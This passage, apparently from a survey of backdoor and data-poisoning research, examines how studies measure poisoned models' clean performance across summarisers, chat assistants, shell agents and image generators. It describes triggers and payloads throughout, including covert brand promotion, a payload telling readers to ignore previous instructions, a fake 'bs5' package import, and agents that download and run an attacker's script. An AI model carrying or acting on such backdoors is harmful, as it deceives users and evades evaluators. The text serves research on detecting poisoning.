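Jiang and colleagues scored the quality of the output on clean inputs and also checked it for the payload. They trained T5-small, a small model that turns one text into another, to summarise US bills and BBC articles, and GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia passages and emails. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples. The triggers were phrases about the planet Mars, and the payload was a passage about tumour lysis syndrome, a medical condition. They trained each model both by full fine-tuning,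 which adjusts all the weights, and by prefix-tuning, which leaves the weights alone and learns a short series of extra inputs. They averaged their results over three runs.

Besides clean ROUGE for summaries and held-out perplexity for continuations, they report Clean Target Match. It is the average share of the payload's key phrases that turn up in the answers to clean inputs:

$$\text{Target Match}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbf{1}[t\text{ appears in }M(x)],$$

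where $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of 12 medical terms and $M(x)$ the model's answer. If 1 clean summary in 100 contains six of the 12 terms and the others contain none, the score is 0.005.

Quality on clean text fell only a little. With full fine-tuning and the trigger at the start of the text, ROUGE-1 on bills fell from 0.546 without poison to 0.536 with 10% poison. The drop on BBC articles was larger, from 0.326 to 0.297, but the score was already down to 0.298 at 1% poison.

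The prefix-tuned models make the fall even harder to interpret. On BBC articles, ROUGE-1 was 0.271 without poison and 0.260 with 1% poison, even though the backdoor did not work at all at that level. With 10% poison, the backdoor worked almost every time, and ROUGE-1 was again 0.260. A working backdoor therefore can't explain the loss. It may come from the altered training examples, or from some other difference between the poisoned runs and their clean-trained control.

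Held-out perplexity moved even less. For fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, it was 25.67 for the control and at most 25.76 for any poisoned version, a rise of at most 0.0034 in the average surprise per token. The average would rise by about that much if every token became a third of a percent less likely, or if one token in 500 became five times less likely and the rest stayed the same. It therefore cannot distinguish harmless drift from a sharp change in a few places, which may be what a poisoner wants.

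In the email experiment, two prefix-tuned versions of GPT-2 had almost the same clean perplexity, 26.67 and 26.68, against 26.46 for the control. One never produced the medical terms on clean emails. The other had a Clean Target Match of 0.053, which means the payload appeared in about one clean email in 19 if it tends to appear whole. Perplexity did not reflect this difference because it was computed on the human-written test emails, which contain no payload, and not on the models' own continuations.

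Jiang and colleagues also measured "sneaky perplexity" by appending the payload to clean inputs and recording how well the model predicted the result. A low value means that the model assigns the payload a high probability even without a trigger. For the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, sneaky perplexity fell from 33.5 for the control to 13.0 with 1% poison. At that dose, the model hardly ever wrote the payload, even with the trigger, and its clean perplexity rose by only 0.03, so the usual clean score did not reveal that the payload had become much more likely. This check requires knowing the payload in advance, so it suits researchers rather than users.

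The scores are averages of three runs, and the standard deviations for perplexity on Wikipedia text are zero to four decimal places, so those runs probably did not vary the training. They can't show how much the score would change if someone trained the same model again.

### Unprompted samples from masked diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, published in May 2026, reports both generative and held-out perplexity for such models. For generative perplexity, GPT-2 Large scored 128 unprompted passages from each model. Held-out perplexity, which the paper calls validation perplexity, is estimated from the loss that training minimises, because these models don't simply predict each next token in turn.

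The paper compares its own attack, ShadowMask, which alters the training procedure, with ordinary data poisoning, which alters only the examples. The models have 139 million parameters. These are the results for models trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, with the trigger word "scooted":

| Model | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Held-out perplexity | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
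| Clean baseline | none | not measured | 5.61 | 11.74 |
| ShadowMask | 0.1% | 78.9% | 5.93 | 12.17 |
| ShadowMask | 2.5% | 100% | 6.07 | 12.54 |
| Data poisoning | 0.1% | 0% | 6.57 | 14.85 |
| Data poisoning | 2.5% | 90.6% | 6.84 | 14.23 |

The paper concludes that ShadowMask largely preserves the model's usefulness, and in this table it does better than data poisoning on both scores. But the worst generative perplexity, 14.85, belongs to a data-poisoned model whose backdoor never worked. Data poisoning with a different trigger word and the same 0.1% of poisoned examples gave 12.51, with an attack success rate of 9.4%. These two models had almost no backdoor, yet they differed by more than two points, which is more than the gap between ShadowMask and the clean baseline. Some of that gap may also come from the length of training, since the clean baseline was trained for 100,000 steps and the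 poisoned models for 75,000.

The two perplexities can also move in opposite directions. In the table, when data poisoning rose from 0.1% to 2.5%, held-out perplexity got worse and generative perplexity got better. A paper that reported only one of them could make the higher rate look either more or less harmful than the lower one, depending on which it reported.

Generative perplexity also depends on how the tester runs the model. The researchers took one poisoned model, trained on web pages, and varied the number of steps it used to fill in the blanks:

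| Steps | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity | 22.25 | 17.11 | 15.51 | 13.45 | 11.77 | 10.71 |

The attack success rate was 100% throughout. Changing the number of steps moved the score by more than 11 points, several times the effect of any poison in the study, so models can be compared fairly only at the same number of steps. Even then the score is noisy. For models of the same description, both at 512 steps, the paper reports 12.65 in its main results and 11.77 in this experiment. The clean baseline for that data set scored 11.24, so the poison appears to worsen the score by 1.41 points by one measurement and 0.53 by the other.

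Generative perplexity, which the paper describes as sensitive to collapsed or degenerate output, rises with gibberish but falls with repetition. It can also fall when the model leaks the payload, if the payload is ordinary English. One payload in the study is a fluent sentence telling the reader to ignore all previous instructions, to which GPT-2 Large would not give a high perplexity. The researchers therefore also searched the unprompted samples for the payload and found none.

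### Which changes move which score

How a given kind of damage changes a score depends on how that score works. The table applies when the damage appears on clean inputs and the tester compares the poisoned model with a good clean-trained control.

| What the poison did to the model | BLEU or ROUGE | Held-out perplexity | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It writes gibberish | Much worse | Usually worse | Much worse | Worse |
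| It repeats itself | Worse | May not change | Looks better | Worse |
| It reverses facts | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| It writes in a different tone | Hardly changes | Slightly worse | Hardly changes | Depends on the clusters |
| It writes the payload, in fluent prose, in 1 answer in 20 | Slightly worse | May not change | Hardly changes | Slightly worse |

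If one of these scores gets much worse, that is good evidence that something is wrong with the model, as when a filter halved a translator's BLEU. Most published attacks report small changes, which are weak evidence that the poison did no harm. The patent summariser lost almost half its positive summaries while its ROUGE-1 changed by only 0.7.

None of the four scores measures whether an answer is correct. For this reason, the masked diffusion paper stopped using perplexity when it moved from free writing to question answering with a larger model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. It used another language model as a judge, which passed 85.3% of the answers from a model tuned on clean data and 82.0% of those from the poisoned model.

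## How is clean performance measured in chat assistants and agents?

People ask chat assistants for legal advice, poems and Python scripts, and they let agents take actions such as running commands on their computers. No collection of reference texts covers all of these uses, so researchers who poison such models use the same tests that developers use on ordinary assistants: exams, open questions graded by another language model, borderline requests that a model might refuse, and tasks whose results a computer can check.

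### Multiple-choice exams

MMLU, the best-known capability benchmark, has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. The score is ordinary accuracy, but there are two ways to obtain it. Some testers let the model write a reply and look for the letter of an option. Others compute the probability that the model gives to the text of each option and count the most probable one as its answer. Long options have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so many testers use normalised accuracy, which divides by length. The model's answer is then

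$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\;\frac{\ln p(a\mid \text{question})}{\text{length of }a}.$$

Suppose the right option is 20 characters long and has a log-probability of −12, while a wrong option is 9 characters long and has a log-probability of −9. The wrong option wins on raw log-probability, but dividing by length in characters gives the right option −0.6 and the wrong one −1.0, so the right option wins.

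When the tester scores a model by its probabilities, the model writes no replies during the test, so a poisoned assistant that opened every reply with an insult could keep its score.

### Open questions and a model that grades them

MT-Bench measures the quality of a model's replies. It has 80 questions on writing, reasoning, coding and other subjects, each with a follow-up, and a strong language model (the LLM judge) grades each answer from 1 to 10.

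In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used MT-Bench to check models they had poisoned with training examples written by an AI agent. One payload was to recommend McDonald's whenever a user mentioned fast food, and another was to describe McDonald's as an AI company. They mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones, trained three chat models on the mixture, and had GPT-4 grade the answers to the first question of each MT-Bench pair. They call the average grade "clean utility". Leaving out the follow-up questions saves money, but the test then no longer measures whether a model can keep track of a conversation.

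These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B and the fast-food payload. The older attack inserts a nonsense word at a random place in the request.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, older attack | Clean utility, older attack | Attack success, AutoBackdoor | Clean utility, AutoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3% | 6.86 | 60.7% | 7.10 |
| 50 | 78.5% | 6.76 | 66.1% | 7.15 |
| 100 | 76.7% | 6.99 | 89.0% | 7.19 |
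| 200 | 94.7% | 6.75 | 96.3% | 7.18 |

Clean utility does not fall steadily with the dose for either attack. This suggests that neither causes gross damage, but an average of 80 grades can hide damage to individual answers. If a poisoned model replaced one of the 80 answers with an advertisement and that answer's grade fell from 7 to 1, the average would fall by 6/80, or 0.075. That is smaller than the changes in the older attack's score from one dose to the next, which range from 0.10 to 0.24 and follow no pattern.

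The gap between the two attacks is harder to explain. AutoBackdoor has higher clean utility than every rival attack in all 24 combinations of model, payload and dose, so chance is an unlikely cause. Yet at the lowest dose the attacks differ in only ten training examples, and MT-Bench has nothing to do with fast food. The judge may have favored a familiar style, since the agent used GPT-4o-mini to write its examples and GPT-4 graded the results. But ten examples seem too few to pass on a style, and some other difference between the training runs may be responsible.

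"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) reported that LLM judges tend to favour the answer they read first, longer answers, and answers from their own family of models, and that they often misgrade mathematics. A tester can deal with order bias by shuffling the answers. The evaluation of the defence for masked diffusion models described earlier did this and also told the judge to ignore length, though such an instruction may not remove the bias completely. Length bias can distort a poisoning study because the poisoned training examples may be longer than the clean ones. The poisoned model would then write longer answers, and its grades would rise even if the answers were no better. To reduce favouritism, the tester can use a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the training data.

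More recent results suggest that judges also miss unwelcome material when it fits the surrounding text. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) planted foreign content in worked solutions used to train reasoning models, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each solution's consistency from 1 to 10. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of the clean solutions caught only 4% of the poisoned ones. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 14% caught 41% of the solutions with the foreign passage appended, but 18% of those in which a language model had blended it in. Similarly, in *AutoBackdoor*, GPT-4 flagged nearly all the requests that contained a nonsense word, but 5% to 8% of those with the agent's natural-sounding triggers.

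Both experiments prompted the judge to look for something wrong. A judge that grades only helpfulness is probably less likely to mark down a fluent recommendation of one brand, so a high MT-Bench score is weak evidence that the model has not started to advertise.

### Needless refusals

A model can also become less useful by refusing too much. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts. The tester counts how many of the harmless prompts the model refuses, fully or partly. A wrong answer counts as compliance, so measuring the quality of the answers requires other tests.

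Poisoning can change refusals because attackers often put refusals into the training data. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, describes an attack that makes a chat model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. The training data contained 400 harmful requests with the trigger and harmful answers, and 400 without the trigger and with the original refusals. The refusals keep the backdoor from activating on inputs without the trigger. They probably also made one model, Mistral-7B, safer. Without a trigger, the original model complied with 84% of the harmful test requests, and its five poisoned versions complied with 51% to 62%.

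On this measure, the poisoned versions behave better on clean inputs than the original model does. They may also have started refusing harmless requests, which XSTest would reveal, but *BackdoorLLM* does not report such a test for them.

In another attack in the same benchmark, the payload is a refusal, so the payload rate on clean prompts also measures needless refusals. It was 0.3% for the original Llama-2-7B and 0.5% to 2.6% for the poisoned versions. The prompts were everyday instructions that few models would refuse, so borderline prompts might have shown a larger change.

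*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a refusal rate for which higher is better. It defines this as the rate of refusal on poisoned samples, but the reported numbers only make sense if the requests were harmful and carried no trigger. For one attack on Llama-2-7B, the refusal rate is 96.5% and the attack success rate is 44%, and a model can't refuse 96.5% of a set of requests while complying with 44% of the same set. On that reading, the score measures whether the model has kept its safety training. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so the refusal rate needs to be reported with a count of needless refusals, which *ELBA-Bench* does not list among its metrics.

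### Running what the model wrote

Programs allow a stricter test because a tester can run them and check the outputs without a reference program or a judge.

Many studies of code give the model several attempts. Pass@$k$ is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A large $k$ in pass@$k$ can hide damage. Suppose poisoning cuts a model's chance of success on each attempt from 40% to 20%. Pass@1 falls by half, which a user who accepts the first answer will notice, but pass@10 falls only from 99% to 89%.

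An executable check can miss harmful behavior that its tests don't cover. In one experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, none of them about web scraping. When asked for a web scraper, the trained model imported a package called "bs5" instead of the genuine "bs4" in 98% of cases. If an attacker published a "bs5" that copied the real package and also stole passwords, the scrapers would work and pass any test of their output. To catch this, a tester would also have to inspect the program's imports and network traffic.

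A "pass rate" for code does not necessarily mean that the code was run. *ELBA-Bench* reports one for ordinary coding requests, but the evaluators shown in its framework are a judge model, keyword matching and a classifier. On Llama-2-7B, the pass rate ranges from 41% to 71% depending on the attack. The same table has no row for an unpoisoned model, so a reader can't tell how much each attack raised or lowered the pass rate.

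### An agent poisoned in pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to measure a poisoned agent's ordinary abilities. It tests whether someone who can only post documents on the web could plant a backdoor in an agent that runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Most earlier studies poisoned a finished model in a short extra round of training, but Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch, so they could follow clean performance through every stage.

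The study pretrained models with the Qwen3 design and 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or any file path containing the word "anthropic", and the payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. Some poisoned documents were mock conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload. Others were ordinary prose, such as release notes, that stated the connection between the trigger and the payload as a fact.

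Then they used only clean data to train each model as an agent, first on examples of instructions and shell commands, then on preferences between safe and unsafe replies, and finally by reinforcement learning on shell tasks with checkable results.

The backdoor survived. With the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the 4B agent produced the payload in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. With the rare string, these rates were 1.8% and 10.5%.

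Hu and colleagues measured clean performance twice. After pretraining, they gave each model five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science and averaged its normalised accuracy. After each later stage, they gave the agent 300 requests in plain English and compared its shell command with a reference command. First-token accuracy requires only that the command begin in the same way, and exact-match accuracy requires that the whole command agree. These are the results for the 4B models:

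| Clean test | Poisoned | Unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks, after pretraining | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| First-token accuracy on shell tasks, after reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 64.6% |
| Exact-match accuracy on shell tasks, after reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The smaller models showed the same pattern, and at every size the benchmark average was within one point of the unpoisoned model's. The payload almost never appeared on clean prompts. This is strong evidence that the poison did not wreck the models.

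The comparison with the unpoisoned model is weaker evidence of small effects. The poisoned benchmark score is an average over both triggers, both kinds of document and three training runs of each combination. The poisoned shell scores average both triggers and three runs for the prose documents. But Hu and colleagues trained only one unpoisoned model of each size. Nobody knows how much its score would have changed with a different random start, so the gap of 2.6 points in first-token accuracy could easily be due to chance. It could also be real, because the poisoned documents may have taught the model a little about shell commands. They covered topics such as networking and databases in the style of manuals and runbooks, and made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 100 million tokens. The gap in exact-match accuracy is smaller, at about one request in 300.

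WinoGrande, one of the five benchmarks, could hardly have shown any harm. It offers two options per question, and the models scored near the 50% that guessing would give, so their scores would have stayed about the same even if the poison had removed whatever skill the test measures. Averaging also dilutes damage, so a loss of five points on one benchmark lowers the average of five by a single point. But Hu and colleagues also plot each benchmark separately, and the poisoned models stay close to the unpoisoned one on all of them.

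The shell scores have a different weakness, because they compare text and run nothing. Take the request "count the lines in notes.txt", for which the reference might be `wc -l notes.txt`:

| Agent's command | Does it do the job? | First-token accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wc -l notes.txt` | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| `cat notes.txt \| wc -l` | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| `wc -w notes.txt` (counts words) | No | 1 | 0 |

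First-token accuracy can count a wrong command as correct, and exact match can count a correct command as wrong. An exact-match score of 11.5% probably greatly understates what the agent can do. If the poison made the agent get options wrong more often while still choosing the right program, first-token accuracy would not change, and exact match starts so low that it has little room to fall.

The team could have used an executable check, since the last training stage used shell tasks with verifiable results and 100 of them were held out for evaluation. Each of those tasks ended after a single turn, but a real agent runs a command, reads the error message and tries again. None of the clean scores the study reports would reflect a drop in that ability.

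### Why a poisoned model can beat its baseline

In the agent study, the poisoned and unpoisoned models performed about equally. Chaudhari and colleagues report poisoned models that were much better than the model they started from. Their attacker publishes a data set of worked solutions that teaches a model to reason step by step. The questions and final answers are correct, and only some of the reasoning contains planted material. In the main experiments, they altered 10 solutions out of 1,000, all in organic chemistry, and trained Qwen2.5-14B on the whole set. The planted material was unrelated to chemistry. One version planted a preference for a brand of VPN (a service that hides a user's internet traffic), and another planted the false claim that a VPN makes its user completely anonymous.

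| Model | Attack success rate | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0% | 78.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| Poisoned to recommend the VPN | 69% | 88.2% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| Poisoned to overstate anonymity | 22% | 88.2% | 45.5% | 33.3% |

MATH-500 and AIME test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the gains on these tests give people a reason to adopt the poisoned data, so an attacker who wants the dataset to spread would try to produce such gains.

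However, the poison did not cause the gains. The baseline is the original model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, and the other 990 solutions taught it to do so. When Chaudhari and colleagues varied the share of altered solutions, starting from none, the benchmark scores barely changed. A clean-trained control, given the same 1,000 solutions without the planted material, would therefore have scored about as well as the poisoned models. Comparing the poisoned models with the original model helps a downloader decide whether the data set is worth using, but it does not show a researcher what the poison did.

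Comparing poisoned models with a baseline can also hide harm. The two poisoned models both look successful against a baseline of 39.4% on GPQA, but their scores differ by 5.5 points. The false claim may have damaged reasoning about science, or the difference may come from variation between training runs.

The gain also depends on the model and the test settings. The same kind of training lowered benchmark scores below the baseline for the 1.5 and 3 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, so a single data set would look harmful on one model and helpful on another. Scores also rose with the number of tokens the model could use for thinking before it answered, so a fair comparison needs the same token limit for both models.

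A bad baseline can have the same effect. *ELBA-Bench* includes an attack that alters the examples in the prompt and trains nothing, so it does not produce a poisoned model in the usual sense, but the same calculation applies. GPT-4o answered 47.5% of a set of common-sense questions correctly without the attack and 73.8% with it. The benchmark's drop rate, which compares the two in the same way as the performance drop rate, is −55%. The malicious examples probably did not make GPT-4o so much better. The older GPT-3.5 scored 66.4% without the attack, which suggests that something was wrong with GPT-4o's baseline, perhaps in how the testers extracted its answers.

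### Three meanings of clean utility

The large benchmarks do not use a single measure of clean performance, which makes attacks harder to compare across papers. *BackdoorLLM* covers eight attack methods in more than 200 experiments, and *ELBA-Bench* covers 12 in more than 1,300. Together with *AutoBackdoor*, they report at least eight different measures.

| Work and task | Clean score | Unpoisoned model beside it? |
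|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM*, poisoned training data | Payload rate without the trigger | Yes |
| *BackdoorLLM*, attacks on reasoning through the prompt | Accuracy | Yes |
| *BackdoorLLM*, defences | Perplexity | No, only the poisoned model before the defence |
| *ELBA-Bench*, classification | Clean accuracy | No |
| *ELBA-Bench*, harmful requests | Refusal rate | No |
| *ELBA-Bench*, code | Pass rate | No |
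| *ELBA-Bench*, attacks on reasoning through the prompt | Accuracy and drop rate | Yes |
| *AutoBackdoor*, recommendations and false claims | GPT-4's grade on MT-Bench | No |
| *AutoBackdoor*, peer review | Agreement with GPT-4o | No |

*BackdoorLLM* does not measure quality for models trained on poisoned data. It reports how often they produce the payload without the trigger, which shows whether the backdoor stays inactive, but a model that had lost most of its abilities could still do well on this measure. The rate is least informative for sentiment classification, where the payload is one of two labels. The original Llama-2-7B gives the attacker's label to 52% of clean reviews, roughly what random guessing would produce.

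The perplexity scores in its defence tests seem to be held-out perplexity, judging by the results for a defence that changes the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of 3, which the researchers chose against the refusal backdoor, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes only 10 times less likely, so the model's writing should get much worse. But perplexity was the same to two decimal places with and without this defence for all five attacks, so the score can't have depended on what the model wrote. Perplexity did rise under a defence that prunes the model's weights, from 7.66 to 11.93 on average.

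Liu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for focusing on attack success and overlooking performance on clean samples. Their own clean scores reveal some broken models. When Llama-2-13B has to sort text messages into spam and genuine, five attacks all reach 100% attack success, but clean accuracy is 93% for one, between 50% and 58% for three, and exactly 50% for the fifth. A score of 50% is what one would expect if the model gave every message the same label and the test set held equal numbers of each kind.

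The less extreme cases are impossible to judge because the table has no unpoisoned model. On a data set of messages labeled by emotion, clean accuracy on Llama-2-7B ranges from 56% to 71.5% across attacks. Either the attack with the lowest clean accuracy reduced it by at least 15 points, or the attack with the highest improved the model.

*AutoBackdoor* uses the term "clean utility" for two measures. For recommendations and false claims, it is a grade out of 10. For the third task, in which a poisoned model gives a glowing review to any paper containing a trigger sentence, it is the share of the model's reviews of clean papers that agree with GPT-4o's in content and verdict. Models that first learned reviewing from clean examples scored 0.65 to 0.85, and models that learned the task and the backdoor together scored 0.21 to 0.52. The training data came from human reviewers at a machine-learning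 conference, so a model that learned to judge papers as those reviewers did would score lower wherever they disagree with GPT-4o.

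## How is clean performance measured for images, speech and other outputs?

Studies of poisoned image generators usually report one or more of FID, Inception Score, LPIPS and CLIP score on clean prompts. To compute each score, the tester runs the pictures through a neural network built for another purpose and compares its outputs. The comparison can be with real photographs, the clean model's pictures or the prompt, and this choice determines what the score measures. Most of the generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

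### Distance from real photographs

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to grade an older kind of image generator. The tester runs many real photographs and many generated pictures through Inception-v3, a photograph classifier, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes for each picture just before it picks a label. Each set of pictures then has a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real photographs,

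$$\text{FID}=\|m-m_w\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right),$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better.

If the network computed only one number per picture, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula would shrink to

$$\text{FID}=(m-m_w)^2+(\sigma-\sigma_w)^2.$$

Suppose real photographs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 on that number.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | FID against real photographs | FID against the clean model's pictures |
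|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoned, less varied pictures | 11 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Poisoned, shifted pictures | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both poisoned models have moved equally far from the clean one, but only the model with less varied pictures has moved away from real photographs. FID against real photographs therefore measures quality, while FID against the clean model's pictures measures change. If a paper reports a low FID without naming the reference pictures, the score could mean either good quality or little change.

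FID compares only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences between real and generated pictures. If each picture were described by a single number, and half the real photographs had the value 7 and half had 13, their mean would be 10 and their standard deviation 3. A generator whose pictures followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would get a perfect FID of 0, although hardly any of its pictures would be typical of the real ones. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) adds that FID depends strongly on how the tester prepares the pictures, which network supplies the numbers and how many pictures are used. FIDs from two papers are therefore rarely comparable.

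Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities' faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by swapping some of them for photographs of other things. FID rose with every increase in damage.

The Inception Score is older than FID and uses the same classifier, but no real photographs. If $p(y_k\mid X_i)$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $k$ for picture $X_i$, and $p(y_k)$ is the average of that probability over all $m$ pictures,

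$$\text{Inception Score}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k}p(y_k\mid X_i)\ln\frac{p(y_k\mid X_i)}{p(y_k)}\right).$$

A higher Inception Score is better. The score is high when the classifier is sure about each picture and the pictures cover many labels. With only two labels, a generator that draws clear dogs half the time and clear cats the other half scores 2, the maximum, while one that draws only dogs scores 1. But a generator that repeats one clear dog picture and one clear cat picture equally often also scores 2.

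Heusel and colleagues converted the Inception Score into a distance, which should rise as images get worse, and computed it on the same damaged faces. The distance fluctuated or stayed flat, and in the worst case it fell as the images got worse.

### Comparing picture with picture, and picture with prompt

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two pictures at a time. To study a poisoned model, the tester gives the clean and the poisoned model the same prompt and the same starting noise, so that any difference between the pictures comes from the model. An image network processes both pictures, and LPIPS adds up the differences between its internal features:

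$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|v_l\odot\left(z^{l}_{hw}-z'^{\,l}_{hw}\right)\right\|^2.$$

Here $l$ runs over the network's layers and $h,w$ over the $H_l\times W_l$ positions in a layer. The features $z$ and $z'$ are scaled to the same length, and the weights $v_l$ are fitted so that the score matches people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Identical pictures score 0. LPIPS measures how much the poisoned model's picture differs from the clean model's, so a poisoned model that drew a better dog than the clean one would get a worse score.

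CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and some papers multiply it by 100. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which hides backdoors in small add-on files for image models, uses CLIP score with FID and LPIPS to check that the model still works normally.

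CLIP scores are hard to compare across papers. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) poisons the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, the parts that turn a prompt into numbers for the image network. On clean prompts the unpoisoned model scores 15.03 and the poisoned versions score 13.8 to 15.8, so the paper concludes that the attacks did no harm. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) treats a score of 15.8 as evidence that a rival attack, which also has an FID of 48.70, did serious damage. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, cite a score of about 0.30, or 30 when multiplied by 100, for a clean model attacked in earlier work. The clean score of 15.03 for Stable Diffusion 3 looks low beside that, probably because the papers used different versions of CLIP or scaled the scores differently.

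CLIP score can also miss gross errors. *BlackMirror* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, measured it on triggered pictures. For an attack that swaps dogs and cats, the average score fell only 5%, from 0.3206 to 0.3046, although the pictures showed the wrong animal. The lowest score in *Tuning Just Enough* is 8% below the clean model's. That fall may be harmless, but it is larger than the one caused by drawing the wrong animal, so "stable" is somewhat too strong a description.

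### Nine attacks on diffusion models

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine attacks on diffusion models and grouped the scores into three categories. Specificity is how reliably the attacker's target appears when the trigger is present. Utility, which corresponds to clean performance, is how well the model works on clean inputs. Efficiency is how much time, training data and other resources the attacker needs.

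They also distinguish five kinds of target, in which the poisoned model draws one fixed image, puts a patch on the picture, replaces an object, adds an object or changes the style. The kind of target and the kind of model limit which utility scores make sense. Some diffusion models take no prompt and produce, for example, only faces. CLIP score compares a picture with its prompt, so it doesn't work for these models, and FID is the natural choice. With a text-to-image model, the tester can also use CLIP score and LPIPS. If the attack replaces objects, an image classifier can also check whether clean prompts still produce the object they name. Lin and colleagues use a vision transformer (ViT) for this and report its accuracy.

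Some attacks are nearly indistinguishable on one of these scores and far apart on another:

| Attacks compared | Utility score on which they are close | Utility score on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion and TPA | FID: 18.44 and 19.25 | LPIPS: 0.0055 and 0.1745 |
| DreamBooth and EvilEdit | ViT accuracy: 48.5% and 49.2% | FID: 38.25 and 17.67 |

Textual Inversion learns a new list of numbers for one placeholder word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a prompt without that word should produce almost the same picture as before. TPA retrains the text encoder, which every prompt passes through. Its LPIPS is about 30 times higher, so its pictures differ much more from the clean model's, but they are almost as realistic by FID. A user would probably be content with either model, but someone checking for tampering against the clean model would find far more signs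 of it in TPA.

Textual Inversion's pictures are almost identical to the clean model's, so its FID of 18.44 must be measured against some other set of pictures, and the clean model's own FID is probably close to 18.44 too. Compared with that score, EvilEdit, which changes a few of the model's weights directly, did no visible harm, while DreamBooth, which retrains the image network on a handful of pictures, did a lot of harm. ViT accuracy would not have shown this, because the classifier only needs to recognise the object, and it can recognise a dog in a picture with the wrong colours, or in the same pose every time.

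Classifiers also don't suit some targets, because a ViT trained to name objects can't detect whether a picture is in the requested style. Lin and colleagues therefore propose using GPT-4o, which can process pictures as well as text, to grade all kinds of target. It can check whether a triggered picture contains the attacker's target and whether a clean one matches its prompt. Researchers then don't have to build a new check for each attack, but the grades have the biases of any LLM judge.

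### An average over everyday prompts

Chen and Zhu argue that CLIP score looks stable in papers on poisoning because testers average it over everyday prompts, few of which relate to the payload. They used a published attack that retrains the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger makes pictures come out black and white. They wrote 120 clean prompts asking for black-and-white pictures in various words, such as "grayscale photo", and 120 matched prompts asking for an ordinary photo or image. The clean and poisoned models generated images for each prompt from the same starting noise, and an untouched copy of CLIP scored the images.

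The two models' scores hardly differed on the ordinary prompts. On the black-and-white prompts, the poisoned model's scores fell by up to 0.10, about a third, and some of the pictures came out in colour. The earlier work on this attack had reported only a small fall, from about 0.30 to 0.28. If one prompt in 100 asked for black and white and each of their scores fell by the full 0.10, the average would fall by 0.001.

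When the payload was a dog instead of a style, prompts about dogs did no worse on average than other prompts ($p=0.83$), though the worst-scoring tenth of them lost slightly more. Textual Inversion left most black-and-white prompts unharmed, which is consistent with its very low LPIPS in *BackdoorDM*.

### When the pictures train another model

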